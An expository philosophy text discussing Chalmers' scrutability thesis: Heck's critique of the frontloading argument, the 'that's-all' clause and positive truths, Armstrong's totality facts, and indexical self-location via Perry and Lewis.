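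Chalmers' lecture also lists the objection that someone might learn a scrutability conditional by observing their own reactions. Suppose Ben notices that whenever he imagines H2O in the rivers, he is inclined to say that water is H2O. He also believes that he is generally right about such things, so he concludes that the conditional is probably true. His evidence is introspective, so his justification is not a priori. But this shows only that people can learn the conditional empirically, just as they can learn that 57 + 65 = 122 from a calculator. A critic would need to show that people cannot learn it any other way, and that what seems to be reasoning about water is really a prediction about their own reactions.

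### Concepts that depend on the world

On many theories, what a person's word means depends on facts outside her. Ben can't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" refers to elms because some people in his community can. If he needs these facts to have the concept, it may seem that he cannot know anything about elms a priori.

Chalmers can say that these facts enable Ben to have the concept without being among his reasons. PQTI also describes these facts, including which trees the experts point to when they make the sound "elm". If Ben understands that he uses the word for whatever the experts use it for, he can suppose that PQTI is true and work out which trees are elms.

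Schroeter objects to the last step. To answer "What are elms?" from a description of the world, Ben needs standards for what counts as a correct answer, and the stronger scrutability theses are plausible only on certain views about these standards. On Chalmers' view, Ben's present understanding of the word settles how he ought to answer, given any complete description. An externalist can say instead that Ben's understanding should change as he learns more about elms and the history of the word, and that no standard he held beforehand determined the answer.

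If that is right, the Bayesian equation may not apply to Ben. The equation assumes that M expresses the same thought before and after he learns E. If learning E changes what he ought to count as an elm, his earlier credence in M given E concerned a slightly different thought. Moving E into the antecedent would not help, because supposing that the experts have discovered something about elms might not change his standards the way learning it would.

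Chalmers' best response is to ask how Ben would know which changes to make. If Ben can recognize a good revision when he has the relevant facts, he should be able to suppose the same facts and say which revision would be right if they held. An externalist has to claim that Ben sometimes can't do this even with unlimited powers of reasoning. That claim is substantial but not absurd, since a person's standards may be partly a product of what has happened to him. Frontloading assumes that Ben can separate his standards from his evidence, and Schroeter's objection gives externalists a reason to doubt that he always can.

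## Removing the added evidence from the base

Frontloading leaves the added evidence, E, in the antecedent. A reasoner starts with "If PQTI holds, then M" and ends with "If PQTI and E hold, then M". Even if she can know the longer conditional a priori, this shows only that M is a priori scrutable from PQTI and E together.

### Kangaroos and letters

Suppose PQTI describes a body in a field near Ben's town that has long hind legs and a thick tail and moves by hopping. Ben can know that if PQTI holds, there is a kangaroo in the field. A critic says that he knows this only because experience has taught him that animals which look and move like this are kangaroos. Frontloading turns Ben's conditional into:

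(PQTI & animals which look and move like this are kangaroos) ⊃ there is a kangaroo in the field

The critic can agree that this is a priori. But the word "kangaroo" now appears on both sides, so Ben has worked out a truth about kangaroos only by using another truth about kangaroos. If each everyday noun needed a clause like this, the base would contain too many clauses to be compact. In the slides on concepts, Chalmers himself calls a scrutability claim about "water" trivial if the antecedent may include knowledge about water.

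Heck calls this the "level-crossing problem" and thinks it may be the central problem for Chalmers' programme. (The level-crossing principles about self-doubt are unrelated.) Chalmers wants to show that truths about animals, towns and elections follow from lower-level truths about particles and experiences. A derivation that uses one truth about kangaroos to reach another doesn't cross from the lower level to the higher one.

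Some additions to the antecedent cause no trouble. If E is a priori, the reasoner can drop it. If E always belongs to one or two extra families of expressions, Chalmers can add those families and keep the base compact. He says (p. 161 of the printed book) that a problem arises only if basic empirical evidence is "open-ended", so that people cannot avoid appealing to evidence about water, kangaroos, trees and so on. People can probably avoid appealing to evidence about kangaroos. Ben probably learned what kangaroos are by seeing animals of that shape, or pictures of them, while other people made the sound "kangaroo", and PQTI describes the shapes, the pictures and the sounds.

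Moral truths are more contested. Suppose Carl secretly reads his flatmate's letters. PQTI describes his eyes moving across the paper, his amusement, and his flatmate's distress when she finds out. Suppose also that Ben can know that if PQTI holds, Carl acted wrongly. An opponent can accept this and say that Ben relies on a moral belief he already has, such as that people have a right to keep their letters private. Frontloading then gives "If PQTI holds and people have a right to keep their letters private, Carl acted wrongly". As Heck observes, the opponent can concede that this conditional is a priori. The opponent denies only that moral truths follow a priori from non-moral ones.

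Chalmers has to show that a reasoner could know a priori which moral truths go with which non-moral facts. Showing that the non-moral facts fix the moral facts, so that no two possible worlds differ only morally, wouldn't be enough. He relies on his general argument for the a priori claim. In his chapter on hard cases, he argues that moral truths are conditionally scrutable and that, given this, the arguments of his fourth chapter are good reasons to accept a priori entailments from non-moral truths to moral ones. So those arguments have to show that E can be removed when it is a moral belief as well as when it is about kangaroos.

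### The full derivation

Chalmers removes E with the help of the Core Knowability thesis, which he has already used in the argument from knowability. He applies the thesis to the conditional that Ben knows. With M for "There is a kangaroo in the field", the derivation runs:

1. Ben is in a position to know that if PQTI holds, then M.
2. By Core Knowability, he can know this conditional on the basis of some core evidence C.
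3. By frontloading, he can know that if PQTI and C hold, then M, with justification that does not depend on C. Since C was all the empirical evidence he needed, he can know this a priori.
4. C is a priori scrutable from PQTI.
5. So Ben can know a priori that if PQTI holds, then M.

The last step is simple logic:

(PQTI & C) ⊃ M

PQTI ⊃ C

∴ PQTI ⊃ M

If PQTI is true, then C is true by the second line, and M follows by the first. Nobody needs experience to make this inference, so if the two premises are a priori, the conclusion is too. "Kangaroo" no longer appears in the antecedent, because C is about shapes, colours, sounds and Ben's own experiences.

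The claim that C is a priori scrutable from PQTI is least secure for colours. Ben's evidence includes the grey-brown colour of the animal's fur, and PQTI contains no colour words. So Chalmers needs the conditional "if PQTI holds, the fur is grey-brown" to be a priori. If Ben needed experience to work out the colour, for instance to learn which kinds of light show colours as they really are, then PQTI ⊃ C would be empirical, and so would the conclusion.

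Heck points out that Chalmers can't establish this by frontloading, because the frontloading argument uses it as a premise. For most of the hard cases in his sixth chapter, Chalmers can argue for conditional scrutability and then use frontloading to get to a priori scrutability. In section 6.14, on secondary qualities, he has to establish a priori scrutability directly. If he can't, he has to add truths about secondary qualities to the base.

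The official Core Knowability thesis covers only ordinary truths, which creates a less obvious difficulty. "Carl acted wrongly" isn't an ordinary truth, because Chalmers counts moral truths as hard cases. Heck adds that even when M is ordinary, the conditional "If PQTI holds, then M" apparently isn't, because PQTI uses the vocabulary of a completed physics. The derivation therefore needs a version of Core Knowability that covers far more than ordinary truths. Heck grants Chalmers such a version and looks for the fault elsewhere.

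(Someone suggested to Heck that Chalmers means to establish only the longer conditional, with the evidence still in the antecedent. But on page 162 Chalmers concludes that M is a priori scrutable from PQTI, and he confirmed to Heck in private that this is the intended conclusion.)

### What Core Knowability has to mean

Heck's main criticism is that the derivation works only if Core Knowability is true on its strict reading, which requires every step from core evidence to the further truth to be a priori. The modest reading also allows inferences that work only because of what the world happens to be like.

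Suppose Ben has seen twenty animals of this shape, heard keepers call each of them a kangaroo, and concluded that all animals of this shape are kangaroos. This inference is good in a world where animals that look alike usually belong to the same species, but would be bad in one where twenty unrelated species looked exactly alike. Perhaps Ben has never thought about this and simply generalizes, as small children do. On the modest reading, he can still know his conclusion on the basis of core evidence. But he cannot know *a priori* that if he has seen and heard these things, all animals of this shape are kangaroos.

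Supposing the evidence E instead of believing it doesn't help. Chalmers defends frontloading by describing a reasoner who suspends judgment about E, supposes that E is true, concludes M because E supports it, and then discharges the supposition. Her resulting belief that if E, then M doesn't rest on her believing E. But if E supports M only because of some further fact about the world, her conditional belief still depends on that fact.

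Heck brings this out with a simpler version of the argument, which applies Core Knowability to the background knowledge E instead of the whole conditional:

(PQTI & E) ⊃ M

C ⊃ E

PQTI ⊃ C

∴ PQTI ⊃ M

Frontloading makes the first line a priori, and the third is the claim about colours and the rest of the core evidence. The second line must also be a priori, but only the strict reading guarantees this. Chalmers makes the same assumption in his own version when he remarks that "C was the total relevant empirical evidence". On the modest reading, C may well be all the *evidence* Ben has, but even after his dependence on C is removed, he still depends on the world being favourable to his inferences.

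Chalmers' version applies Core Knowability only to conditionals with PQTI as their antecedent. It therefore needs a strict thesis only about those conditionals, not the wider thesis that every knowable truth follows a priori from core evidence. Heck finds it very hard to see how anyone could argue for the narrower thesis without an argument for the wider one. The narrower thesis is also nearly the same as the conclusion. If PQTI ⊃ M is a priori, someone can know it without any evidence, so the narrower thesis is trivially true of it. Few people who doubt that these conditionals are a priori would accept the narrower thesis as a premise.

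### Why the strict reading makes frontloading redundant

If Core Knowability is true on its strict reading, a chemist could start from bubbles, weights and colours and work out by a priori steps alone that water is H2O. Heck argues that a priori scrutability then follows almost at once. Anyone who had the chemist's evidence would be in a position to know that water is H2O without using anything else she had learned from experience. So would someone who knew the corresponding facts about bubbles, weights and colours in some other way, since Chalmers holds that how she learned them doesn't affect what she can later conclude. A reasoner who merely supposes those facts can therefore know a priori that if they hold, water is H2O. If the facts themselves follow a priori from PQTI, then so does "Water is H2O".

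This is the argument from knowability again, with background knowledge excluded from the beginning. Like the frontloading argument, it relies on the claim about colours and the claim that it makes no difference how someone learned a fact, but it doesn't use the frontloading principle. So once Chalmers has a premise strong enough to complete the frontloading argument, he no longer needs frontloading.

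The conclusion so far covers only knowable truths, but Chalmers says that his reasons for extending the thesis to unknowable truths work just as well for the a priori version. In any case, as Heck notes, Block and Stalnaker's objection is about "Water is H2O", which people already know, so a result about knowable truths would be enough to answer it.

Chalmers might reply that frontloading remains in the step from "She could infer M if she knew these facts" to "She can know a priori that if these facts hold, then M". Heck is tempted by this reply but rejects it, because the step doesn't involve background knowledge and Chalmers treats it as little more than conditional proof. Heck also doubts that much depends on the step. Without it, the argument would still show that anyone who *learned* the base could work out the rest a priori, which may be enough for many of Chalmers' purposes. Even if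 the step does count as frontloading, the argument still needs the strict reading.

The strict reading assumes a lot. PQTI gives a reasoner the position of every hydrogen and oxygen atom before she asks what water is. On the strict reading, she must reach the same answer from evidence that includes nothing about chemical composition, without using experience to justify any step. Someone who doubts that the inference from atoms to water is a priori is unlikely to accept that the longer inference from bubbles to atoms to water is. Heck therefore says that relying on the strict reading would beg most of the questions at issue.

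Chalmers offers a reason to think that the modest reading leads to the strict one. In section 4.9 he argues that every inference that depends on experience has a related one with an explicit belief, S, as a premise, as when Ana adds "Hazier hills are normally farther away" to her reasoning about two hills. Frontloading S makes the inference a priori, but S then takes E's place in the antecedent. To remove S, Chalmers says, we can "apply the original arguments for A Priori Scrutability to the new case". The main one is the frontloading argument, which works only on the strict reading. But the strict reading assumes that people can do without inferences that depend on experience, which is what he was supposed to show in section 4.9. Heck concludes that the reasoning is circular.

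### Tracing background knowledge back in stages

Chalmers makes a more intuitive suggestion in his third chapter. He concedes that the argument from knowability lets the reasoner use background knowledge, but says one can extend the argument to that knowledge itself. If Ben relies on a belief about keepers, that belief has core evidence behind it too. If it also depends on a further belief, one can ask what evidence supports that belief, and so on. It seems this process should eventually leave only core evidence.

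Heck develops this into an argument from repeated frontloading, while noting that Chalmers never quite gives it. Suppose that PQTI supports M only with the help of background knowledge E₀. On the modest reading, core evidence C₀ supports E₀, but perhaps only given E₁. Then core evidence C₁ supports E₁, perhaps only given E₂. Frontloading each background claim gives a series of a priori conditionals:

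(C₀ & E₁) ⊃ E₀

(C₁ & E₂) ⊃ E₁

(C₂ & E₃) ⊃ E₂

and so on. Chalmers would need it to follow that all the core evidence together implies E₀:

(C₀ & C₁ & C₂ & …) ⊃ E₀

The conditionals and the core evidence together don't entail E₀. Suppose all the Cs are true and all the Es are false. Each conditional in the series has a false E in its antecedent, so they are all true. The core evidence is true as well, but E₀ is false.

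The argument works if the series ends. Suppose C₂ supports E₂ on its own, so that C₂ ⊃ E₂ is a priori. Then E₂ follows from C₂, E₁ follows from C₁ and E₂, and E₀ follows from C₀ and E₁. PQTI settles all the core evidence, so it settles E₀ and therefore M.

Human beings have only finitely many beliefs, but Heck isn't sure that this makes the series end, since PQTI may be infinitely long and Core Knowability concerns what people *could* know, not what they do know. The more serious problem is that the series may loop, even with only two beliefs.

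Suppose there are two clocks in Ana's house, one in the kitchen and one in the hall, and she sees that they always show the same time. If she knows that the hall clock is right, she can work out that the kitchen clock is right. If she knows that the kitchen clock is right, she can work out that the hall clock is. Both of these conditionals are a priori:

(The clocks agree & the hall clock is right) ⊃ the kitchen clock is right

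(The clocks agree & the kitchen clock is right) ⊃ the hall clock is right

But the agreement of the clocks doesn't imply that either of them is right, because both could be ten minutes slow.

Core Knowability says only that Ana *could* know about each clock from core evidence, and on the modest reading she may use what she knows about the other clock to do so. It doesn't imply that she trusts each clock only because she trusts the other, which would be circular. She may have learned in some third way that both clocks are right. With clocks, that way would probably lead back to core evidence, such as the position of the sun at noon. But Heck's point is that the modest reading doesn't guarantee this for every piece of background knowledge. An opponent of Chalmers probably thinks that people know some background truths without basing them on core evidence.

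Chalmers could exclude such loops by returning to the stronger Core Evidence thesis, but he chose Core Knowability to avoid relying on it.

Another idea is to deal with all the background knowledge at once. Let E be the conjunction of every truth that isn't core evidence. If someone could know E on the basis of core evidence C, it may seem that no other background knowledge could be left over. But on the modest reading, the inference from C to E may itself depend on some fact S about the world. Frontloading then gives (C & S) ⊃ E. S is one of the truths in E, but this doesn't allow anyone to remove it from the antecedent. If we ask only about S itself, we get

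(C & S) ⊃ S

which is true but useless.

Heck illustrates this with a view about the external world. Someone might hold that Ana can learn from experience that there is an external world, but only through inferences that yield knowledge because there is one. Frontloading her knowledge gives the conditional "If I have these experiences and there is an external world, there is an external world". The example shows why core evidence may not be enough by itself. It threatens PQTI less, because P already contains truths about material bodies. A reasoner can conclude from those truths that there is an external world, without using her experiences.

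### What is left of the conclusion

A priori scrutability could still be true. Heck is sceptical of it and more sympathetic to W. V. Quine, who argued that experience could in principle lead people to revise any belief. But Heck claims only that the frontloading argument fails to establish the thesis. If Core Knowability is true on its strict reading, the argument is redundant, but that doesn't count against the thesis, which then has a shorter proof. If Core Knowability is true only on its modest reading, the argument doesn't support the thesis, and any support must come from elsewhere.

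The argument from elimination is a possible alternative, since it doesn't use Core Knowability. Heck treats it as an argument for conditional scrutability. It would also support a priori scrutability if Ben could see a priori that PQI contradicts every hypothesis on which M is false. But the critic can repeat her objection by saying that Ben uses experience to recognize these contradictions.

Heck recommends arguing for a priori scrutability one case at a time, by showing that the presuppositions in each case are harmless. Frontloading remains useful here because it requires a critic to name the background knowledge E. Chalmers then needs to show only that this E is a priori scrutable from PQTI, without tracing it back to anyone's evidence. For example, P gives the distance of every hill and the state of the air in front of it, so a reasoner can check whether hazier hills are normally farther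 away. PQTI also describes every kangaroo and every occasion on which someone has used the word, so a critic would have to say what else Ben could need from his visits to the zoo.

The same method works less well for Chalmers in other cases. If E is the claim that no further substance always accompanies H2O, PQTI may settle it, but only if the "that's-all" truth excludes the extra substance. If E is the claim that people have a right to keep their letters private, it is hard to find anything in PQTI that could replace it. Chalmers would then have to show that E is a priori or add moral truths to the base.

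Heck thinks *Constructing the World* would then set out a research programme instead of establishing its thesis, and that this would not diminish the book much. Chalmers already has to argue separately that psychological, social and moral truths are conditionally scrutable. Without a general argument from conditional to a priori scrutability, he has to argue separately for the a priori version too.

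## The "that's-all" clause and negative truths

To know that water is H2O and not some extra substance that always accompanies H2O, a reasoner has to know that there is no such substance. A list of what exists doesn't settle negative truths like this unless we add that the list is complete. T, the "that's-all" truth, is supposed to add this.

Suppose a world contains only three particles, and a reasoner's base gives the mass and position of each. She can infer that there are at least three particles but not that there are exactly three, because everything in the base would still be true if there were a fourth. For the same reason, she can't infer that there are no ghosts. Adding "There are no other particles" would settle the number of particles but not rule out ghosts, and adding "There are no ghosts" would not rule out angels, demons and all the things for which nobody has a word. A base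 with a separate clause for each of these would not be compact, so Chalmers wants one clause that covers them all.

PQI has the same gap. P may rule out a ghost that throws vases across the room, if the laws in P have no exceptions and don't mention ghosts. But if ghosts are neither physical nor phenomenal, as deRosset assumes, PQI has no bearing on whether there is a ghost that never moves anything.

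### Positive truths

Chalmers restricts T to the claim that PQI implies every positive truth, since PQI doesn't imply that there are no ghosts. Roughly, a truth is positive if adding something to the world couldn't make it false. More precisely, according to his glossary, a sentence is positive if, whenever it holds in a scenario, it also holds in every scenario that *outstrips* that one. One scenario outstrips another if it contains an intrinsic duplicate of the other as a proper part. For example, a scenario with three particles outstrips one with just two of them.

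The definition refers to duplicates because a scenario includes everything there is, so it can't be part of a larger one. A larger scenario can only contain a copy of it.

A truth is *anti-positive* if its negation is positive. Some sentences are neither:

| Sentence | Could an addition make it false? | Could an addition make its negation false? |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three particles | No | Yes, a third particle |
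| There are no ghosts | Yes, a ghost | No |
| All life is based on DNA | Yes, a creature without DNA | No |
| There are exactly three particles | Yes, a fourth particle | Yes, a third particle where there were two |
| The tallest person is male | Yes, a taller woman | Yes, a taller man |

Even an ordinary biological claim like "All life is based on DNA" is anti-positive, so a reasoner needs T, the "that's-all" clause, to work it out. "The tallest person is male", an example from deRosset, is neither positive nor anti-positive. According to deRosset, Chalmers relies on the principle that every truth follows a priori from some combination of positive and anti-positive truths. This seems right for the tallest person, since a reasoner who knows everybody's height and sex, and that there is nobody else, can work out whether the tallest person is male.

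Some everyday truths are less positive than they look. Imagine a scenario that contains only a one-tonne boulder in empty space, and a larger scenario that contains a copy of this boulder enclosed in another nine tonnes of rock. The copy would arguably be only the core of a boulder, so "There is a one-tonne boulder" would be false in the larger scenario. To count as a boulder, a rock can't be part of a larger one, and many words for bodies work the same way. This makes little difference to PQI, since P describes the soil and air around every actual boulder, but it shows that the distinction between positive and negative truths isn't grammatical.

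### Two ways of stating T

deRosset reports that Chalmers considers several proposals on pages 151–155 of *Constructing the World*. PQI doesn't contain every truth, and it doesn't imply every truth by logic, by meaning or by necessity, since it plausibly doesn't imply the absence of ghosts in any of these ways. The version that Chalmers uses is:

T: PQI implies every positive truth a priori.

The glossary also defines T as the claim that the actual scenario is a *minimal* scenario in which PQI holds, so it doesn't outstrip any other scenario in which PQI holds. It treats the claim about positive truths as one example of a minimality claim.

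Both versions give the right result for the three particles. If there were also a ghost, the scenario would outstrip one in which the same list holds without a ghost, so it would not be minimal. "There is a ghost" would also be a positive truth that the list doesn't imply.

The two versions differ in truth value when a base leaves open which things exist. Suppose a base contains only "There is either a red particle or a blue one", and there is in fact just one particle, a red one. This scenario is minimal, since an empty scenario would not satisfy the base. But "There is a red particle" is a positive truth that the base doesn't imply, so the version about positive truths is false.

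PQI might be incomplete in the same way. Some philosophers think that mass has a hidden intrinsic nature, called a quiddity, in addition to its role in physics. If P describes only the role, two scenarios could agree on all of PQI but differ in which quiddity plays that role, and neither would outstrip the other. The minimality version of T could then be true, but PQTI would not settle which quiddity is the actual one. The other version of T would be false, so PQTI would not be a class of truths. Rewording T can't help, because a claim that nothing further exists doesn't specify which quiddity plays the role.

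The glossary's definition of "outstrips" needs a small correction for infinite worlds. Suppose one endless row of particles goes heavy, light, heavy, light and so on, and another alternates the same way but starts with a light one. Removing the first particle from either row leaves a duplicate of the other. On the glossary's definition, each scenario therefore outstrips the other, so neither can be a minimal scenario with an endless alternating row, although neither contains anything superfluous. Chalmers and Jackson's 2001 definition avoids this problem. As Krämer describes it in *Grounds and Truthmakers* (2023), one world outstrips another only if the second does not also contain a duplicate of the first.

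T is not positive, since adding a ghost to the world would make it false. So T doesn't have to follow from PQI, and Chalmers doesn't need a second "that's-all" clause to cover the first. But T could turn out to be false. If ghosts exist, PQTI is the wrong base, and Chalmers would have to add whatever truths are needed to work out that they exist.

### Deriving "There are no ghosts"

Let A be "There are ghosts", and let □ mean "it is a priori that". deRosset describes the ingredients of the derivation, which runs:

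1. A is positive.
2. ¬□(PQI ⊃ A)
3. By T, if A is true, then □(PQI ⊃ A).
4. So A is not true.
5. So PQTI ⊃ ¬A.

For the first line, the reasoner must recognize that a world with a ghost would still have a ghost whatever was added to it. She can do this by reflecting on what a ghost is.

The second line takes more. She must recognize that no a priori reasoning, however long, leads from PQI to ghosts. She might do this by describing a scenario in which PQI holds and there are no ghosts, and seeing that the description is coherent. She also has to know this line a priori, or the conclusion would depend on experience. deRosset points out that the derivation therefore needs a principle like the characteristic principle of the modal logic S5:

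¬□X ⊃ □¬□X

In words, if something is not a priori, then it is a priori that it is not a priori. This is a strong principle, since a mathematician who searches for years without finding a proof doesn't thereby know that the theorem is unprovable. An ideal reasoner might be able to survey all possible a priori reasoning and see that none of it leads to X, but this ability goes beyond what Chalmers already requires of her. The principle seems harmless for ghosts, though, since even an ordinary person can see that facts about particles and human experiences don't imply that a house is haunted.

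The third line applies T to A, and the fourth follows logically from the second and third. The reasoner only has to know which sentences PQI consists of, so that she can tell what it implies, and she never uses PQI as a premise.

The same steps work for any anti-positive truth. To derive "All life is based on DNA", if it is true, let A be the positive sentence "Some life is not based on DNA". PQI can't imply A, because truths don't imply falsehoods. In the toy world, the reasoner derives "There are exactly three particles" by taking "at least three" from the list and using T to rule out a fourth. The University of Glasgow's *The Logic of Totality* gives the general relationship: if a description implies every positive truth, then the description *together with the claim that it does so* implies every truth.

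### The logic of "that's it"

Jackson used a related idea in the 1990s to define physicalism. Requiring the physical truths to imply all others would be too demanding, because they don't imply that there are no angels, and the absence of angels is compatible with physicalism. Jackson therefore considered minimal physical duplicates of our world, which are worlds physically exactly like ours that contain nothing beyond what this requires. On his definition, physicalism is true if every such world duplicates ours in all respects. Jackson's clause applies to the physical truths alone, so a dualist will think that a minimal physical duplicate lacks experience, whereas T applies to PQI, which already includes experience. His definition also concerns what is possible, while T concerns what someone could rule out by reflection.

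Since the truth of physicalism depends on what such a clause implies, Leuenberger's *Total Logic* (2014) works out its logic. Leuenberger adds a "that's it" operator to propositional logic and builds a model theory for it from Chalmers and Jackson's suggestion. He then proves determination results for several systems. A result of this kind shows that the theorems of a system are exactly the formulas that hold in every model of a certain class, so its rules neither allow an invalid inference nor miss a valid one. (*Total Logic–Erratum* (2014) followed a month later.)

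In an abstract for the University of Glasgow's *Workshop* on totality in 2017, Leuenberger analyses "p, and that's it" as

p & B¬p

where B behaves like the "necessarily" of modal logic. If B means "in every scenario that this one outstrips", the formula means that p holds here and in no smaller scenario. Let p be "There are at least three particles". In a world with exactly three, p is true, but it is false in every smaller scenario, so the whole formula is true. In a world with four particles, or with three particles and a ghost, p is also true in a smaller scenario, so the formula is false.

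Unlike with ordinary logical vocabulary, adding to a description under the "that's-all" operator T can remove conclusions. "There are three particles, and that's it" implies that there are no ghosts, but "There are three particles and a ghost, and that's it" doesn't. So T has to apply to all of PQI at once.

Krämer thinks that the minimality account gets some cases wrong. Suppose Jack describes his breakfast by saying, "I had eggs, I had bacon, and I either had coffee or I didn't, and that's it." He seems to leave open whether he had coffee. But the part about coffee is a logical truth, so his description holds in the same worlds as "I had eggs and bacon". On the minimality account, adding "that's it" to either description therefore implies that he had no coffee. Krämer instead starts with what would make the description true, which is either eggs, bacon and coffee, or eggs and bacon without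 coffee. Applying "that's it" to each of these separately leaves both possibilities open.

Krämer seems right about Jack, but his account would be awkward for scrutability. "Either there is a particle in this region or there isn't" is true of every empty region and uses only the vocabulary of P. If the base contained sentences like this, then on Krämer's account T would leave open whether the empty regions are empty. On the minimality account, including them makes no difference. Chalmers therefore has a good reason to prefer the minimality account for his purpose, even if it isn't the best account of what people mean by "that's it".

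### How much T adds to the base

T is only one clause, but it may contain too much. The version about positive truths uses "a priori" and "true". Chalmers wants to define conditional scrutability without the notion of the a priori, so it would be odd if the reasoner needed this notion to understand her base. The word "true" is also suspicious, because a base could use it to encode every other truth.

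T doesn't work like that, because it would hold even in an empty scenario. The only positive sentences true in that scenario are those that would be true whatever existed, and PQI trivially implies them. So a reasoner who supposed only that PQI implies every positive truth could not infer that anything exists. T sets an upper limit on what there is, and she has to infer from PQI that there are rivers and kangaroos.

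The minimality version avoids both "a priori" and "true", but it uses the notion of a scenario. In his glossary, Chalmers suggests modelling scenarios as classes of complete sentences in the vocabulary of a base. A sentence about our world that left out T would be incomplete, because it would leave open whether there are ghosts. The account therefore risks circularity if scenarios are built from base sentences, the base includes T, and T is defined in terms of scenarios. Chalmers can avoid this by starting with an informal understanding of what it is to add something to a world. Leuenberger's operator is another option, since a base could include B as a basic expression, just as it includes "not" and "every". The drawback either way is one more family of expressions.

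### Armstrong's totality facts

The philosopher David Armstrong also used a "that's-all" clause, but to explain what in the world makes negative truths true. Raimondi (2023), in *Something Negative about Totality Facts*, illustrates Armstrong's answer with the sentence "Our roses are not blue". The positive facts about the roses are that they are red, a metre tall, standing in a white vase and so on. Armstrong adds one higher-order fact, that these are *all* the positive facts about them. Together, these facts guarantee that the roses are not blue. A single totality fact for the whole world would replace countless separate absences, much as T replaces a long list of clauses about ghosts and angels.

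Armstrong and others think that totality facts are more acceptable than absences because they make a causal difference. In an example by Matthew Tugby, someone touches a wire carrying a current of 100 milliamperes and survives with burns, because only a larger current would have killed her. The fact that the current was 100 milliamperes *and no more* seems to explain why she survived. Raimondi replies that absences can explain things in the same way, as a lack of water can explain why a plant died. Raimondi also considers the stricter test of whether a totality fact has causal powers of its own, and argues that it has none beyond those of the positive facts it collects.

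Raimondi also disputes the remaining advantage of totality facts, which is economy. An explanation should include everything relevant and nothing else, but a fact about the whole world includes much that is irrelevant to the colour of some roses.

Chalmers doesn't have to take a side in this dispute, because a reasoner can suppose the truth T and reason from it whether or not a special fact makes it true. It also doesn't matter that most of T is irrelevant to any given conclusion. The inference from "There are no ghosts anywhere" to "There are no ghosts in the attic" is valid even though the premise also covers the cellar.

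### Ghosts that play a role

T deals easily with idle ghosts, but less easily with extra things that do what physical things seem to do, and do it better. One example is deRosset's non-physical caloric fluid, which he develops from a line of thought in Block and Stalnaker. It would play the role of temperature better than molecular motion does, although PQI would still be true.

The derivation that uses T to exclude ghosts fails at its first line when applied to the fluid, because "There is caloric fluid" is not positive. By definition, the fluid has to be *typically* involved when molecular motion has its effects. Adding enough regions in which the motion worked directly would make the fluid a rare anomaly that no longer fit the definition. "There is no caloric fluid" isn't positive either, since adding the fluid would make it false. deRosset finds the same pattern in "Temperature is molecular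 motion" and in the claim that the causes of heat have a simple structure.

These sentences resemble "The tallest person is male". A reasoner can work that out from a list of people plus the truth that there is nobody else. For temperature, she would need a list of everything that might play the role plus the truth that there are no other candidates. deRosset doesn't see how she could get this from truths that don't already concern temperature or caloric fluid.

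deRosset considers one reply. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be all the substances that could conceivably be caloric fluid. "C₁ exists or C₂ exists or …" is plausibly positive, so T would exclude all of them, just as it excludes ghosts. But the reasoner also has to know a priori that the list is complete, and this doesn't follow from each candidate being a priori one of those on the list. In the toy world, each of the three particles a, b and c is a priori identical to a, b or c, since everything is identical to itself. Yet it is not a priori that *every* particle is a, b or c, because there might have been a fourth. deRosset allows that the inference might still be valid for caloric fluid, but thinks Chalmers would have to argue for this.

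A simpler approach is to look for a positive sentence that would be true if there were any such fluid. "There is something non-physical" won't work if "non-physical" is used in deRosset's sense. He counts a substance as non-physical if stating the macrophysical truths requires no term for it, so even mud may count. PQI presumably implies that there is mud, so T can't exclude everything non-physical in this sense.

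A better candidate, setting aside numbers and other abstract objects, is "Something has a part that is neither made of physical things nor an experience". This sentence seems to be positive, and PQI doesn't seem to imply it, so T excludes such things. If caloric fluid had a part of this kind, T would exclude it. If it were made entirely of physical things, P would describe those things and how they move, and the reasoner could check whether they play the role. She would then have a complete list of candidates for the role and could compare them. A critic could replace the fluid with an extra non-physical *property* of ordinary molecules, but "Something has a basic property that is neither physical nor experiential" looks positive too. So T can probably exclude these hypotheses, although the reasoner needs general principles about parts and basic properties that the ghost derivation didn't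 require.

The minimality version avoids the question of whether "There is caloric fluid" is positive, but it may still fail to exclude the fluid. If the fluid merely accompanies molecular motion, the scenario with the fluid outstrips one without it, so it isn't minimal. But deRosset's fluid stands between the motion and its effects, which the motion would cause directly if the fluid were absent. If causal connections are intrinsic to the things they connect, the physical part of the scenario with the fluid is not a duplicate of the scenario without it, so neither outstrips the other. The minimality version then excludes the fluid only if Chalmers leaves causal connections out of what counts as a duplicate.

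If T does exclude these substances, Ana no longer needs the appeal to simplicity that Block and Stalnaker's objection relied on. She can reject an extra substance that accompanies H2O because it conflicts with what she is supposing. She might still need a preference for simple hypotheses to *believe* T, since no observation could show that there are no undetectable extra substances. But in the conditional and a priori versions, she only has to suppose T. In the inferential version she has to know it, so Block and Stalnaker can still ask how she could do so without relying on simplicity.

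## Indexical truths and self-location

The "that's-all" clause completes the list of what exists, but a reasoner who knows the whole list may still not know which person on it she is. The base therefore includes indexical truths, the "I" in PQTI.

### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He wanted to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess, so he pushed his cart around a tall counter, and the trail grew thicker with each lap. Finally he realized that he was the shopper he was trying to catch.

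Perry had believed all along that the messy shopper was leaving a trail. Liao (2012) explains in *What Are Centered Worlds?* that this belief and his later belief "I am leaving a trail" correspond to exactly the same possible worlds. So Perry learned who he was rather than anything new about what the world is like, and he stopped chasing the shopper only after he learned it. The word "now" works the same way. In *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, Ball recalls Perry's example of an absent-minded professor who knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon but gets up from his desk only when he thinks "It starts now".

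Perry lacked ordinary information about the shopper, such as what the shopper looked like, and more of it might have ended his search sooner. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, rules out missing objective information as the explanation by imagining two gods who know every objective truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows all this, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that each may see every part of the world equally perfectly, and so cannot tell where he is viewing it from.

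If the gods' experiences differed, they could use them to work out who they were. For example, a god who felt cold, and knew that only the god on the coldest mountain felt cold, could conclude that he was that god. People can often do the same with PQT, because Q describes everyone's experiences. Suppose Ana assumes PQT without I, and finds that only one subject in history has an experience exactly like the one she is having. She can conclude that she is that subject. The conditional version allows this because she may rely on introspection, so it needs I only for people who have experiential duplicates. The a priori version doesn't let her rely on introspection, so it needs I for everybody.

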